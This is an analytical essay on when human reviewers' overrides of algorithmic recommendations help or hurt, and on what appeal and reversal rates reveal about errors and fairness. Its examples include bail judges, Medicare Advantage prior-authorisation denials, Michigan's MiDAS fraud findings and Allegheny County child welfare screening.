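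That comparison can't show how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly addressed this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who were hired there later. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, green applicants who had to wait stayed about 14% longer and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Green applicants stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, and that estimate is imprecise. Applicants who were eventually hired may also differ from those who never were.

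The records also don't include job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly show an exception. The researchers repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, and the result held. They could also measure output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers had accepted shorter stays in return for more productive workers.

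These are correlations across managers, and the firms did not grant discretion at random, but they are still fairly strong evidence that many exceptions were mistakes. A firm with complex jobs or teamwork might get a different result, because an interviewer there could learn more about qualities that a test can't measure.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm there predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained, and detained 12% of those it would have released.

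A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, however well she chooses them. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of her defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants the same way would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

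The difficulty is that judges had detained some of those low-scoring defendants, just as banks never observe whether refused applicants would have repaid. The researchers got round this with the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. The method has three steps:

1. Take all defendants below a given risk score. For each judge, calculate the share she released and the share of those released who then missed court or were arrested.
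2. Plot the judges on a graph and draw a line through the points. Some judges released nearly everyone in the group, so the line has to extend only a little further to show what would have happened if all of them had gone free.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores, which gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate, and compare every judge with it.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

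Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody, which would mean that the detained defendants were on average less risky than the released ones. That estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the gap could be due to chance. The main finding holds up better, since at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed nothing about the remaining defendants. The 90% figure also appears in the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

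The result depends on what the judges were supposed to achieve. By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, so detaining someone for any other reason counts as a mistake. The results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, in case the judges cared more about some of these than others.

The working conditions also gave the judges little chance to do better. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Judges who hear from both lawyers might have more to add.

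### Testing recommendations in a randomised trial

An algorithm's advice may not improve judges' decisions, even if most judges do worse than the algorithm when they depart from it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a different bail tool, in which a judge saw the tool's recommendations in some cases but not in others. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate.

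Random assignment is another way to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose a court randomly divides 1,000 defendants into two groups of 500, and the judge sees recommendations only for the second. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would misbehave if released without cash bail, and the comparison doesn't require knowing that number. If 60 of those released without bail misbehave in the first group and 50 in the second, the judge must have set bail for about ten more of the people who would have misbehaved in the second group than in the first. If the judge set bail for the same total number of people in both groups, the recommendations helped.

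The trial measured the effect of seeing the advice, not the effect of rejecting it. Advice can fail to help because the judge ignores it or follows it in the wrong cases. The first seems more likely here, because *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), based on preliminary data from the trial, found that the advice had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The paper also suggested that the tool's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a community considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. A judge who overrides a harsh recommendation may therefore agree with the tool about the risk but disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

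The trial involved one judge, but other research has reached similar conclusions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to the advice.

### The same override rate with opposite effects

Angelova and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, although the average judge did not. They also compared the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm with all the others. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the data the algorithm used.

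| | Weaker judges | Stronger judges |
|---|---|---|
| How often they overrode the algorithm | About the same | About the same |
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm at the same release rate | 3.5 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
| Release rate after an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime | 5.6 points lower | No clear change |

A court that monitored only override rates could not have told these judges apart. Forcing everyone to override less would have prevented many of the weaker judges' mistakes, but it would also have prevented the stronger judges' corrections.

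Some of the gap in the second row is due to luck, because the researchers sorted the judges by their results. But luck can't explain all of it, since judges' performance persisted from the first half of their cases to the second. For every extra point of misconduct predicted from a judge's first half, the second half showed an extra 0.69 points on average.

A car parts retailer found a similar split within one group of staff. The company used a data-driven tool to decide which products its stores should stop selling, and its merchants could override the tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment in which the company randomly assigned stores so that, for the same product, some followed the tool and others followed the merchants. The company could then observe the profit from both decisions. A court cannot do this, because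 it can't both release and detain the same person, and defendants differ from one another more than units of the same product do.

Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by about 6%. The merchants did better than the tool with products whose sales were still growing, but worse with mature and declining products. This is plausible because a part for a recent car model has a short sales history that probably understates future demand, and a merchant may know that more of those cars will soon need repairs. An old part has years of sales data, so the merchant has less to add. The company would have made more money by allowing overrides only for growing products than by allowing or banning all of them.

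Comparing override rates between organisations is no more reliable. The Allegheny workers declined 34% of the mandatory labels and the bail judges overrode 18% of the recommendations they received, yet there is better evidence of good judgement among the Allegheny workers.

### What reviewers know

The successful overrides mostly came from people with relevant information the software lacked. The Allegheny workers had the call and the correct records. The merchants probably knew something about newer cars. The doctors who overrode the blood-thinner alerts could presumably see that the patient was switching from one drug to the other.

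To investigate why some judges made better decisions than others, Angelova and colleagues predicted each judge's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The predicted decisions were about equally good for stronger and weaker judges. The stronger judges' actual decisions were better than predicted and the weaker judges' were worse, so the difference probably came from how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

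Giving judges more information is not enough, because it can also mislead them. The weaker judges were less willing than the stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also set money bail more often, while the stronger judges more often required drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision before trial. The stronger judges' advantage may therefore come partly from helping defendants stay out of trouble, and not only from predicting who would.

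The evidence from medicine is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which algorithmic predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. Newer imaging software might produce a different result. Angelova and colleagues also cite two studies of doctors who depart from written guidelines. In one, most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences between patients. In the other, doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew more.

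Reviewers also need to be able to see the error. Anyone who opens the file can see that a zero is wrong for a family with a long history with the county, but even a careful reviewer cannot see that one defendant's risk score is slightly too high. An organisation whose reviewers check facts can therefore reasonably expect a much higher detection rate than one whose reviewers second-guess forecasts. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that showing the Allegheny workers the inputs behind each score might not have helped. The workers might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

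### Feedback and incentives

People can improve their overrides only if they learn how earlier ones turned out. The recruiters in the hiring study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so a recruiter might never hear that his favourites had left after two months. A judge never learns whether a defendant she detained would have turned up for trial.

The feedback that judges do get can be misleading. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges behaved after handling a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for murder or another serious violent crime. Such crimes are rare, and a different judge had usually released the person, so the case gave them almost no information about the next defendant. Yet the weaker judges released noticeably fewer people over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges barely reacted. The overall release rate returned to normal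 by the fourth shift.

Staff also respond to how an override might affect them personally. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behaviour afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges overrode fewer recommendations without making noticeably better decisions.

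Recommendations can also protect the person who follows them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. After a mistake, a judge can point to the software only if she followed it. The override rate therefore partly reflects which mistakes judges expect to be blamed for. A court could change the rate by changing who takes the blame, even if the algorithm and the judges' ability to predict misconduct stayed the same.

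## Whether appealed decisions resemble the rest

Most appeals in Medicare Advantage succeed, and critics infer that most of the other denials were wrong too. That inference depends on why the other patients didn't appeal. If they knew their cases were weak, appealed denials will be wrong far more often than the rest, but if they never learned that they could appeal, the two groups may be much alike. An audit suggests that unappealed denials in Medicare Advantage were wrong much less often than appealed ones. In Michigan, however, where software issued findings of benefit fraud, most of the findings that nobody appealed also turned out to be wrong.

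### How people drop out

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes three steps that people take before a dispute begins. Naming is realising that an experience has harmed you. Blaming is holding someone responsible and believing that something might be done about it. Claiming is asking that person or organisation for a remedy. The paper gives the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For years they took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the job. They could seek compensation only once they saw this as an illness and held their employer or the manufacturer responsible.

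A woman whose bank refuses her a loan can drop out at any of these steps. She may assume that her income was too low and never suspect a mistake. She may notice that the bank used the wrong salary but blame herself for filling in the form badly. Or she may blame the bank but give up when she can't find out where to complain. The appeal rate counts only people who complete all three steps.

Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most people drop out early, and suspected that naming matters more than any later decision. They were proposing a framework and cited studies from the 1970s, so their article can't be used to estimate what share of a benefit office's claimants drop out at each step. They also explained that this is hard to measure because a researcher who asks workers about their symptoms may make them realise that they are ill. Similarly, a survey that asks claimants whether their refusal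 was correct could prompt some of them to check.

Medicaid data provide a little evidence on people who stop partway through the appeals process. When a privately managed Medicaid plan rejects an appeal, the patient can ask for a state hearing, but patients did so for only 2% of the denials that plans upheld, according to KFF's *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*. The other patients, or their doctors, had already appealed once, so they evidently knew about the denial and objected to it. KFF suggests that they may not have known about the hearing or may have found the process too complicated. Some may also have accepted the plan's second answer, and the 2% figure doesn't distinguish them from those who gave up.

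### Weighing an appeal

Someone who knows about a decision and how to contest it still has to judge whether an appeal is worth the trouble. A simple rule is that she appeals if her chance of success, multiplied by the benefit of winning, outweighs the time, worry and any fees involved.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and winning an appeal is worth $1,000 to each patient. An appeal is then worth an average of $900 to each of the 100 patients with a 90% chance of winning, $400 to each of the 300 with a 40% chance, and $50 to each of the 600 with a 5% chance. The table shows what happens at three different costs of appealing.

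| Cost of appealing | Appeals | Successful appeals | Reversal rate | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dollars | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 24% |
| 300 dollars | 400 | 210 | 52.5% | 21% |
| 600 dollars | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9% |

The insurer's decisions are the same in every row. When it makes appealing harder, fewer patients appeal and a larger share of them win, so a critic who sees that 90% of appeals succeed may conclude that the decisions have got much worse. At a cost of 600 dollars, the 900 patients who don't appeal include 150 who would have won, more than the 90 who do win, yet the insurer could still say that 90% of patients accepted its decisions.

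One would therefore expect a burdensome appeals process to produce a low appeal rate and a high reversal rate. These rates don't prove that the process is burdensome, because the example assumes that patients know their chances. If patients couldn't tell strong cases from weak ones, each might assume the average chance of 24%. Only those with an hour to spare would appeal, and if free time were unrelated to the merits, about 24% of appeals would succeed however few were filed.

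The reversal rate also depends on how much a successful appeal is worth. If winning were worth $20,000, a 5% chance of winning would be worth $1,000, so everyone would appeal at any of the three costs and the reversal rate would be 24%. This may partly explain why insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for nursing facilities in June 2024 but only 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. Rehabilitation stays cost more, averaging $20,124 under the government-run version of Medicare in 2018, compared with $11,592 for nursing facilities, so a weak case is more often worth appealing. Insurers also have more to lose on these stays and may defend the denials harder.

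The strongest cases also don't always reach an appeal. Suppose the 100 patients with a 90% chance of winning are recovering from surgery, and the effort of appealing is equivalent to losing 1,000 dollars for them and 300 dollars for everyone else. Only the 300 patients with a 40% chance would then appeal. The reversal rate would be 40%, and it would leave out the 100 strongest cases.

### Why plaintiffs might win half their trials

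Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in the courts, where most disputes settle before trial. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) presents a model of which disputes go to trial.

In their model, the two sides settle unless they disagree enough about who will win. Suppose an injured driver sues for 100,000 dollars and a trial would cost each side 10,000. If both sides think she has a 90% chance of winning, she expects to net 80,000 dollars from a trial and the defendant expects to pay 100,000. Both would do better with any settlement between those sums. But if she thinks her chance is 70% and the defendant thinks it is 40%, she will want at least 60,000 and the defendant will offer at most 50,000, so they go to court. With these costs, they go to trial only if her estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points.

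Disagreements that large arise mostly in close cases. Suppose every case has a strength from 0 to 100, and the court finds for the plaintiff above 60. Each side estimates the strength with a small error. Both sides can predict the verdict when the strength is 20 or 95. At 61, the plaintiff may estimate 64 and the defendant 58, so they expect opposite verdicts. Trials therefore cluster around 60. If about as many cases lie just above 60 as just below it, plaintiffs will win about half of their trials, even if most people who sue have hopeless cases.

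The 50% prediction requires small errors and equal stakes on both sides. A drug company that fears a thousand similar claims has more to lose from a verdict than one patient has to gain. It may settle the cases it could lose and win most of the remaining trials.

Scholars have since found much more support for selection than for the 50% prediction. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee conclude that nearly all models of litigation, and a large body of evidence, show that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. They also find that most other models do not support the 50% prediction. Steven Shavell argued in 1996 that any plaintiff win rate is possible, as Gelbach (2016) recounts. *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* treats 50% as a limiting case and tests the fuller model, in which the win rate depends on the legal standard, the size of the errors and how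 unequal the stakes are. That model fitted the data for four of six case types.

Administrative appeals differ from the lawsuits in the model, and the differences matter more than the size of the parties' errors. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan usually can't bargain with it beforehand, so the most obvious mistakes, which in a lawsuit would lead to an early settlement, remain uncorrected when appeals begin. If the insurer gives in after receiving the appeal, that counts as a reversal in the statistics, whereas a settled lawsuit doesn't count as a win at trial. The insurer also decides the first appeal, and only the patient chooses whether to file one.

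So there is no reason to expect half of appeals to succeed. A reversal rate of 80% isn't suspicious just because it is above 50%, and a rate of 50% doesn't show that the process is balanced. The part of Priest and Klein's argument that still applies is that we can learn little about the average case from the cases people fight to the end.

### An audit of Medicare Advantage denials

The most direct way to learn about unappealed decisions is to re-examine a random sample of all decisions. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general, did this with a sample of 247 eligible denials from the first week of June 2019, issued by 15 insurers that covered nearly 80% of members. Coding experts checked the files against Medicare's rules, and physicians judged whether the patient needed the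 care.

The reviewers found that 13.3% of denials (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The method tended to favor the insurers, because a denial could stand without further discussion if one physician thought the care unnecessary, while three physicians had to agree before the reviewers counted care as necessary.

According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of 1,000 denials, that is 75 appeals and about 60 reversals. If every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was right, 73 of the 133 wrong denials were never appealed. About 8% of the 925 unappealed denials would then have been wrong, compared with 80% of the appealed ones.

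The audit casts doubt on the assumption that every reversal corrected an error. The reviewers estimated that only 28 in 1,000 denials (2.8%) both involved a request that met the rules and had been reversed by the insurer within three months. That is fewer than half of the 60 reversals. Insurers had reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed, so presumably nobody had appealed the other 105 wrong denials.

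| Per 1,000 denials in 2019 | If every reversal corrected an error | Using the audit's count of corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 133 | 133 |
| Wrong denials among the 75 appealed | 60 (80%) | 28 (37%) |
| Wrong denials among the 925 unappealed | 73 (8%) | 105 (11%) |

The right-hand column treats all 28 corrections as the result of appeals, although a few had other causes. It also combines one week at 15 insurers with a full year at all of them, and leaves out reversals that took longer than three months. The figure of 28 could plausibly be from 14 to 57. If 28 is roughly right, many successful appeals involved denials that an outside expert would have let stand. Those appeals may have succeeded because the patient's doctor sent new documents or the insurer gave in on a case it could have defended.

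On either calculation, appealed denials were wrong several times as often as the rest. Critics who treated the reversal rate as the error rate for all denials would have overestimated the error rate about sixfold. The insurers' defence was more accurate than their evidence justified, since about 87% of the denials were right by this standard. But appeals had corrected only about a fifth of the wrong denials within three months.

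The inspector general also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. Of the refused claims, 18.1% met the rules, and insurers had reversed about a third of these wrong refusals within three months. Hospitals and doctors file most of these disputes to get paid for their work, and they usually employ billing staff. They plausibly pursue more of the wrong denials than patients do, but the samples are too small to be sure that the difference is real.

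America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade group, called the report misleading and pointed out that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). That approval rate is compatible with a 13.3% error rate among denials. If 5% of requests are denied, the two rates imply that insurers wrongly refuse about 0.7% of all requests. The trade group's point is fair, but it doesn't answer the inspector general, who was asking about denials.

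A better objection is that the standard for judging denials was unclear. Some insurers refused a CT scan or an MRI because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's rules contain no such requirement, but its officials said that insurers could add criteria if these were based on evidence and did not contradict the rules. The HHS Office of Inspector General could not tell whether officials would have allowed some of the denials it had counted. For coverage from 2024, a federal rule prohibits prior authorisation requirements that make insurers' coverage more restrictive than government-run Medicare, so the same denials would be harder to defend today.

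Insurers' criteria have therefore changed since 2019, and so has the share of requests they deny. We can't tell from the audit how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials in 2024 were wrong. The audit also covered decisions by staff and software together.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to detect benefit fraud. The system decided many cases without human involvement. The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed, and Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

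| How the agency made the finding | Unappealed findings | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both together | 62,784 | about 70% |

Another 4,955 cases had gone through appeals, so people had appealed only about 7% of the findings, almost the same rate as in Medicare Advantage in 2019. The reversal rate on appeal was high in Michigan too. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), from the trade publication Open Minds, reports a state audit's finding that appeals upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time, though the audit may not have covered exactly the same cases.

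These two rates alone do not distinguish the programmes, but about 70% of Michigan's unappealed findings were wrong, compared with roughly 10% of Medicare Advantage's unappealed denials. In Michigan, the assumption that unappealed findings were like the appealed ones would have been nearly right, especially for cases the computer had decided alone.

A higher figure, 93%, is accurate for the first batch of cases but too high for the review as a whole. In December 2016 the agency announced that it had overturned that share of the 22,427 cases reviewed so far, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). In 2017 it turned to about 28,000 more cases, and by May it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance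 fraud determinations* (2017).

These percentages measure how often the agency was wrong to find fraud. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the reversals involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. If the only test were whether the state had overpaid them, many of the findings would count as correct. But fraud carries a penalty, and someone who makes an honest mistake on a form shouldn't have to pay it. The agency's review of its own cases is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but the agency had little reason to exaggerate how often it had wrongly accused people.

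Inadequate notice seems to explain why so few people appealed. According to the Associated Press (2017), claimants in a class action alleged that the software sent questions to online accounts that people never looked at, then decided against them when they didn't reply. Open Minds reports that the state auditor also found the agency's notices inadequate in 2014, so that people could not appeal in time. Many of these people never reached what Felstiner and colleagues call naming. They didn't know there was anything to appeal, so they can't have weighed their chances. Whether someone checks an old online account probably has little to do with whether they committed fraud, so the people who did appeal were not a selection of the strongest cases.

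Whether appealed decisions resemble the rest also depends on the type of error. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a major fault in how MiDAS imported data, which often led it to accuse people without all the information it needed. A fault like that can affect strong and weak cases alike, and when 85% of findings are wrong, almost any group of them will be mostly wrong. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, the wrong denials were scattered among many correct ones, and a doctor could often tell which were worth contesting.

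### How the appeals body affects the result

The reversal rate depends on who hears the appeals and under what rules, even when the same people appeal the same decisions. Suppose 100 people appeal to a tribunal. Of their decisions, 30 were plainly wrong, 40 were borderline and 30 were plainly right, judging by the documents the agency had.

- A tribunal that changes only unreasonable decisions will reverse the 30 that were plainly wrong.
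- A tribunal that decides each case afresh might also take a different view of half the borderline cases, which brings the total to 50.
- If people can also submit new evidence, some of the decisions that were right on the old file will change. If there are 15 of these, the total is 65.

The reversal rate could therefore be 30%, 50% or 65% with no difference in the agency's work. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of all the unemployment agency decisions that came before them. The agency said that hearings often bring out facts it hadn't been given. That defence is reasonable, but weaker if the agency sent its questions to accounts that people didn't check.

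An outside reviewer can change what an insurer does before a case reaches that reviewer. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines every denial that the insurer upholds on appeal. In privately managed Medicaid, only about 2% of upheld denials go on to a state hearing, so insurers have less reason to correct doubtful denials themselves.

The reversal rates fit this explanation. In 2019 about a third of Medicaid appeals succeeded, a far smaller share than in Medicare Advantage. But Medicaid plans also refused a larger share of requests. They refused one in eight that year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023), while Medicare Advantage insurers had refused one in 20 in 2018. The programmes cover different patients and services, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it is a good reason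 not to read Medicaid's lower reversal rate as a sign of better decisions.

Automatic review can also make the reversal rate exceed the share of appealed denials that were wrong. Preparing a file for an outside reviewer takes staff time, so an insurer may pay for a cheap scan even if it thinks the denial was right. The independent reviewer then receives mostly denials that the insurer is confident about. If she upholds nearly all of them, critics may suspect her of favouring the industry, when the insurer has already reversed the denials it expected her to overturn.

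### Reversals that leave the system unchanged

A reversal helps the person who appealed, but it helps others only if someone finds out why the decision was wrong and corrects the cause. In one case in the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused to pay $668 for a 74-year-old man's radiation therapy because its software had misread the authorised dates. After the provider disputed the refusal and sent a screenshot of the approval, the insurer paid and reported that it had updated the software.

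In another case, an insurer's software used the wrong taxpayer number for a physiotherapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network when it was in it. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspector general asked for the file. One file, rather than a large sample, was enough to find the fault once someone asked how the mistake had happened. The insurer paid the $108 and reported that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

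Michigan's unemployment agency may not have learned much from the hearings it lost. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* reports that Carolyn Hayes, a claimant from Ypsilanti, said nobody from the agency came to her hearing, where the judge ruled that she had not committed fraud.

If an organisation treats each reversal as a single case, the appeal rate limits how much harm appeals can undo. Suppose a fault produces 10,000 wrong findings and 7% of the people affected appeal and win. The agency clears 700 people and continues to penalise 9,300 for the same mistake. To help them, it has to reopen cases that nobody contested. Michigan's agency at first resisted doing so. Its spokesman told WDET that state law barred it from re-examining cases more than a year old, while Congressman Sander Levin warned that the state could lose $100 million in federal funding if the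 agency didn't re-examine them. The agency eventually reviewed the cases, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

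## What differences between groups show about fairness

Michigan's agency at first corrected only the fraud findings that people appealed. An organisation that does this can leave one group with more uncorrected mistakes than another, even if its software was equally accurate for both.

Suppose an insurer's software denies 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 100 of the denials in each group are wrong. Claimants appeal 40% of the wrong denials in group A and 10% in group B. They appeal none of the correct denials, and every appeal succeeds.

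| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 100 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong denials that remain | 60 | 90 |

The software was wrong about both groups equally often, though an analyst who saw only the successful appeals might conclude that it treats group A four times as badly. Group B ends up worse off because fewer of its members appealed. The software didn't create that gap, but the insurer can close it by re-examining the denials that nobody contested.

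Equal numbers of reversals don't show that the software treated both groups fairly either. If it had wrongly denied 400 claims in group B, a 10% appeal rate would have produced 40 reversals, the same as in group A, and left 360 people without money they were owed.

### Why one group may have a higher rate

A gap in override or appeal rates has at least four possible explanations, and several can be true at once:

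- The software makes more mistakes about one group, perhaps because it has poorer records on them. Reviewers who are equally careful with everyone will then override more of that group's outputs.
- Reviewers treat the groups differently. An officer may accept one applicant's refusal and look for a reason to overturn another's, although the two files are alike.
- The groups bring different kinds of cases.
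- One group finds it harder to appeal, or expects less from an appeal.

Override rates can differ widely between groups because their mix of cases differs, even if no one treats the groups differently. Suppose loan officers override 20% of outputs for self-employed applicants and 4% for employees, whichever group the applicant belongs to. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B are self-employed, the override rates are 5.6% for group A and 12% for group B. The gap disappears when the bank compares the two groups separately for self-employed applicants and for employees.

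That comparison would show that the officers treat both groups alike, but the software could still be unfair to group B. If the software handles self-employed people's income badly, group B is subject to more of its mistakes, and the bank would miss this by dismissing the gap as a difference in case mix.

### Money bail in Kentucky

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without requiring them to post money bail. Judges already had the scores, so only the recommendation was new, and they could still require bail. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reported that the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

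Albright found that judges followed recommendations against money bail less often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Before judges received these recommendations, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk scores avoided money bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were ten percentage points more likely to avoid it. Albright used high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as a comparison group and estimated that the recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants.

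Most of the racial gap came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges trusting the recommendation for white defendants and ignoring it for Black ones. When Albright's analysis allowed for each judge responding differently to the new policy, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less.

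Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 defendants whom the state recommends for lenient bail. The first judge overrides 40% of the recommendations and the second 70%, and neither considers race. If 100 of the first judge's defendants and 500 of the second's are Black, and the rest are white, the judges together override the recommendation for 390 of 600 Black defendants (65%) and 710 of 1,400 white defendants (51%).

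A discrimination complaint against either judge would fail on these figures. The state's policy would still help white defendants more than Black defendants with the same scores, and the state could try to make the judges more consistent.

It is less clear why the Kentucky judges differed. They are elected, and Albright suggests that those in more racially mixed places may have expected the recommendation to protect them less from political blame if a released defendant committed a crime. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant once Albright accounted for whether the county was rural. The comparison also doesn't show which judges made better decisions, because it measures how they responded to the recommendation, not how many of their overrides were mistakes.

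### Child welfare in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, staff discretion reduced the racial gap in child welfare investigations. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares hotline workers' decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child its tool labelled high risk. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. The workers investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

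The team's original paper put the gaps at 20 and 9 points. The county then told the researchers that it used different data and exclusion rules for its own analysis, and sent them a new dataset. The main result held with the new data, and it doesn't seem to depend on the threshold for an investigation. If the county had investigated only children with the "mandatory" label, the gap would have been 11.7 points, and if it had investigated everyone labelled medium risk or higher, 13.9 points.

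However, the gap was much the same before the workers had the tool, when they investigated 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children. So it is more accurate to say that they prevented the tool from widening the gap than that they narrowed it. They may have done this partly by deciding as they always had, which would fit their ability to work around the tool's faulty scores.

A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily fairer. An unnecessary investigation can be traumatic for a family, and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Workers could investigate both groups at the same rate and still make these mistakes more often for one of them. The researchers therefore also compared accuracy between the groups. It differed by 5.8 points for the workers' decisions and would have differed by 13.6 points for the tool's.

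This is better evidence of fairness, but the accuracy measure is questionable. In the original analysis, the tool on its own was 4.5 points more accurate overall than the workers. In the new analysis, it was two points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which was better. They also point out that the measure uses the outcomes the tool was built to predict, not the ones the workers had in mind, and that an investigation can affect the outcomes being measured.

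### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

| | Racial gap if staff had always followed the tool | Racial gap in actual decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky: decisions not to set money bail | 3.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Allegheny County: decisions to investigate | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |

The main reason is that overrides had opposite effects on the people concerned. Kentucky's recommendation was always lenient, so a judge who rejected it treated the defendant more harshly. In Allegheny County, the tool labelled about two-thirds of Black children high risk, and a worker who rejected that label spared the family an investigation.

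In both places, staff departed from the tool more often for Black people. Kentucky judges rejected the lenient recommendation about ten percentage points more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny County, the investigation rate was 17.7 percentage points below what the tool would have produced for Black children, compared with 6.9 points for white children. The overrides widened the racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed it in Allegheny County, but readers could not learn this from a report that said only that overrides were more common for Black people.

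Kentucky's decisions were also spread across counties where judges had very different habits and saw very different defendants, while Allegheny's workers all served one county. Working in a single county doesn't guarantee equal treatment, but it rules out differences between counties as a source of a gap between groups.

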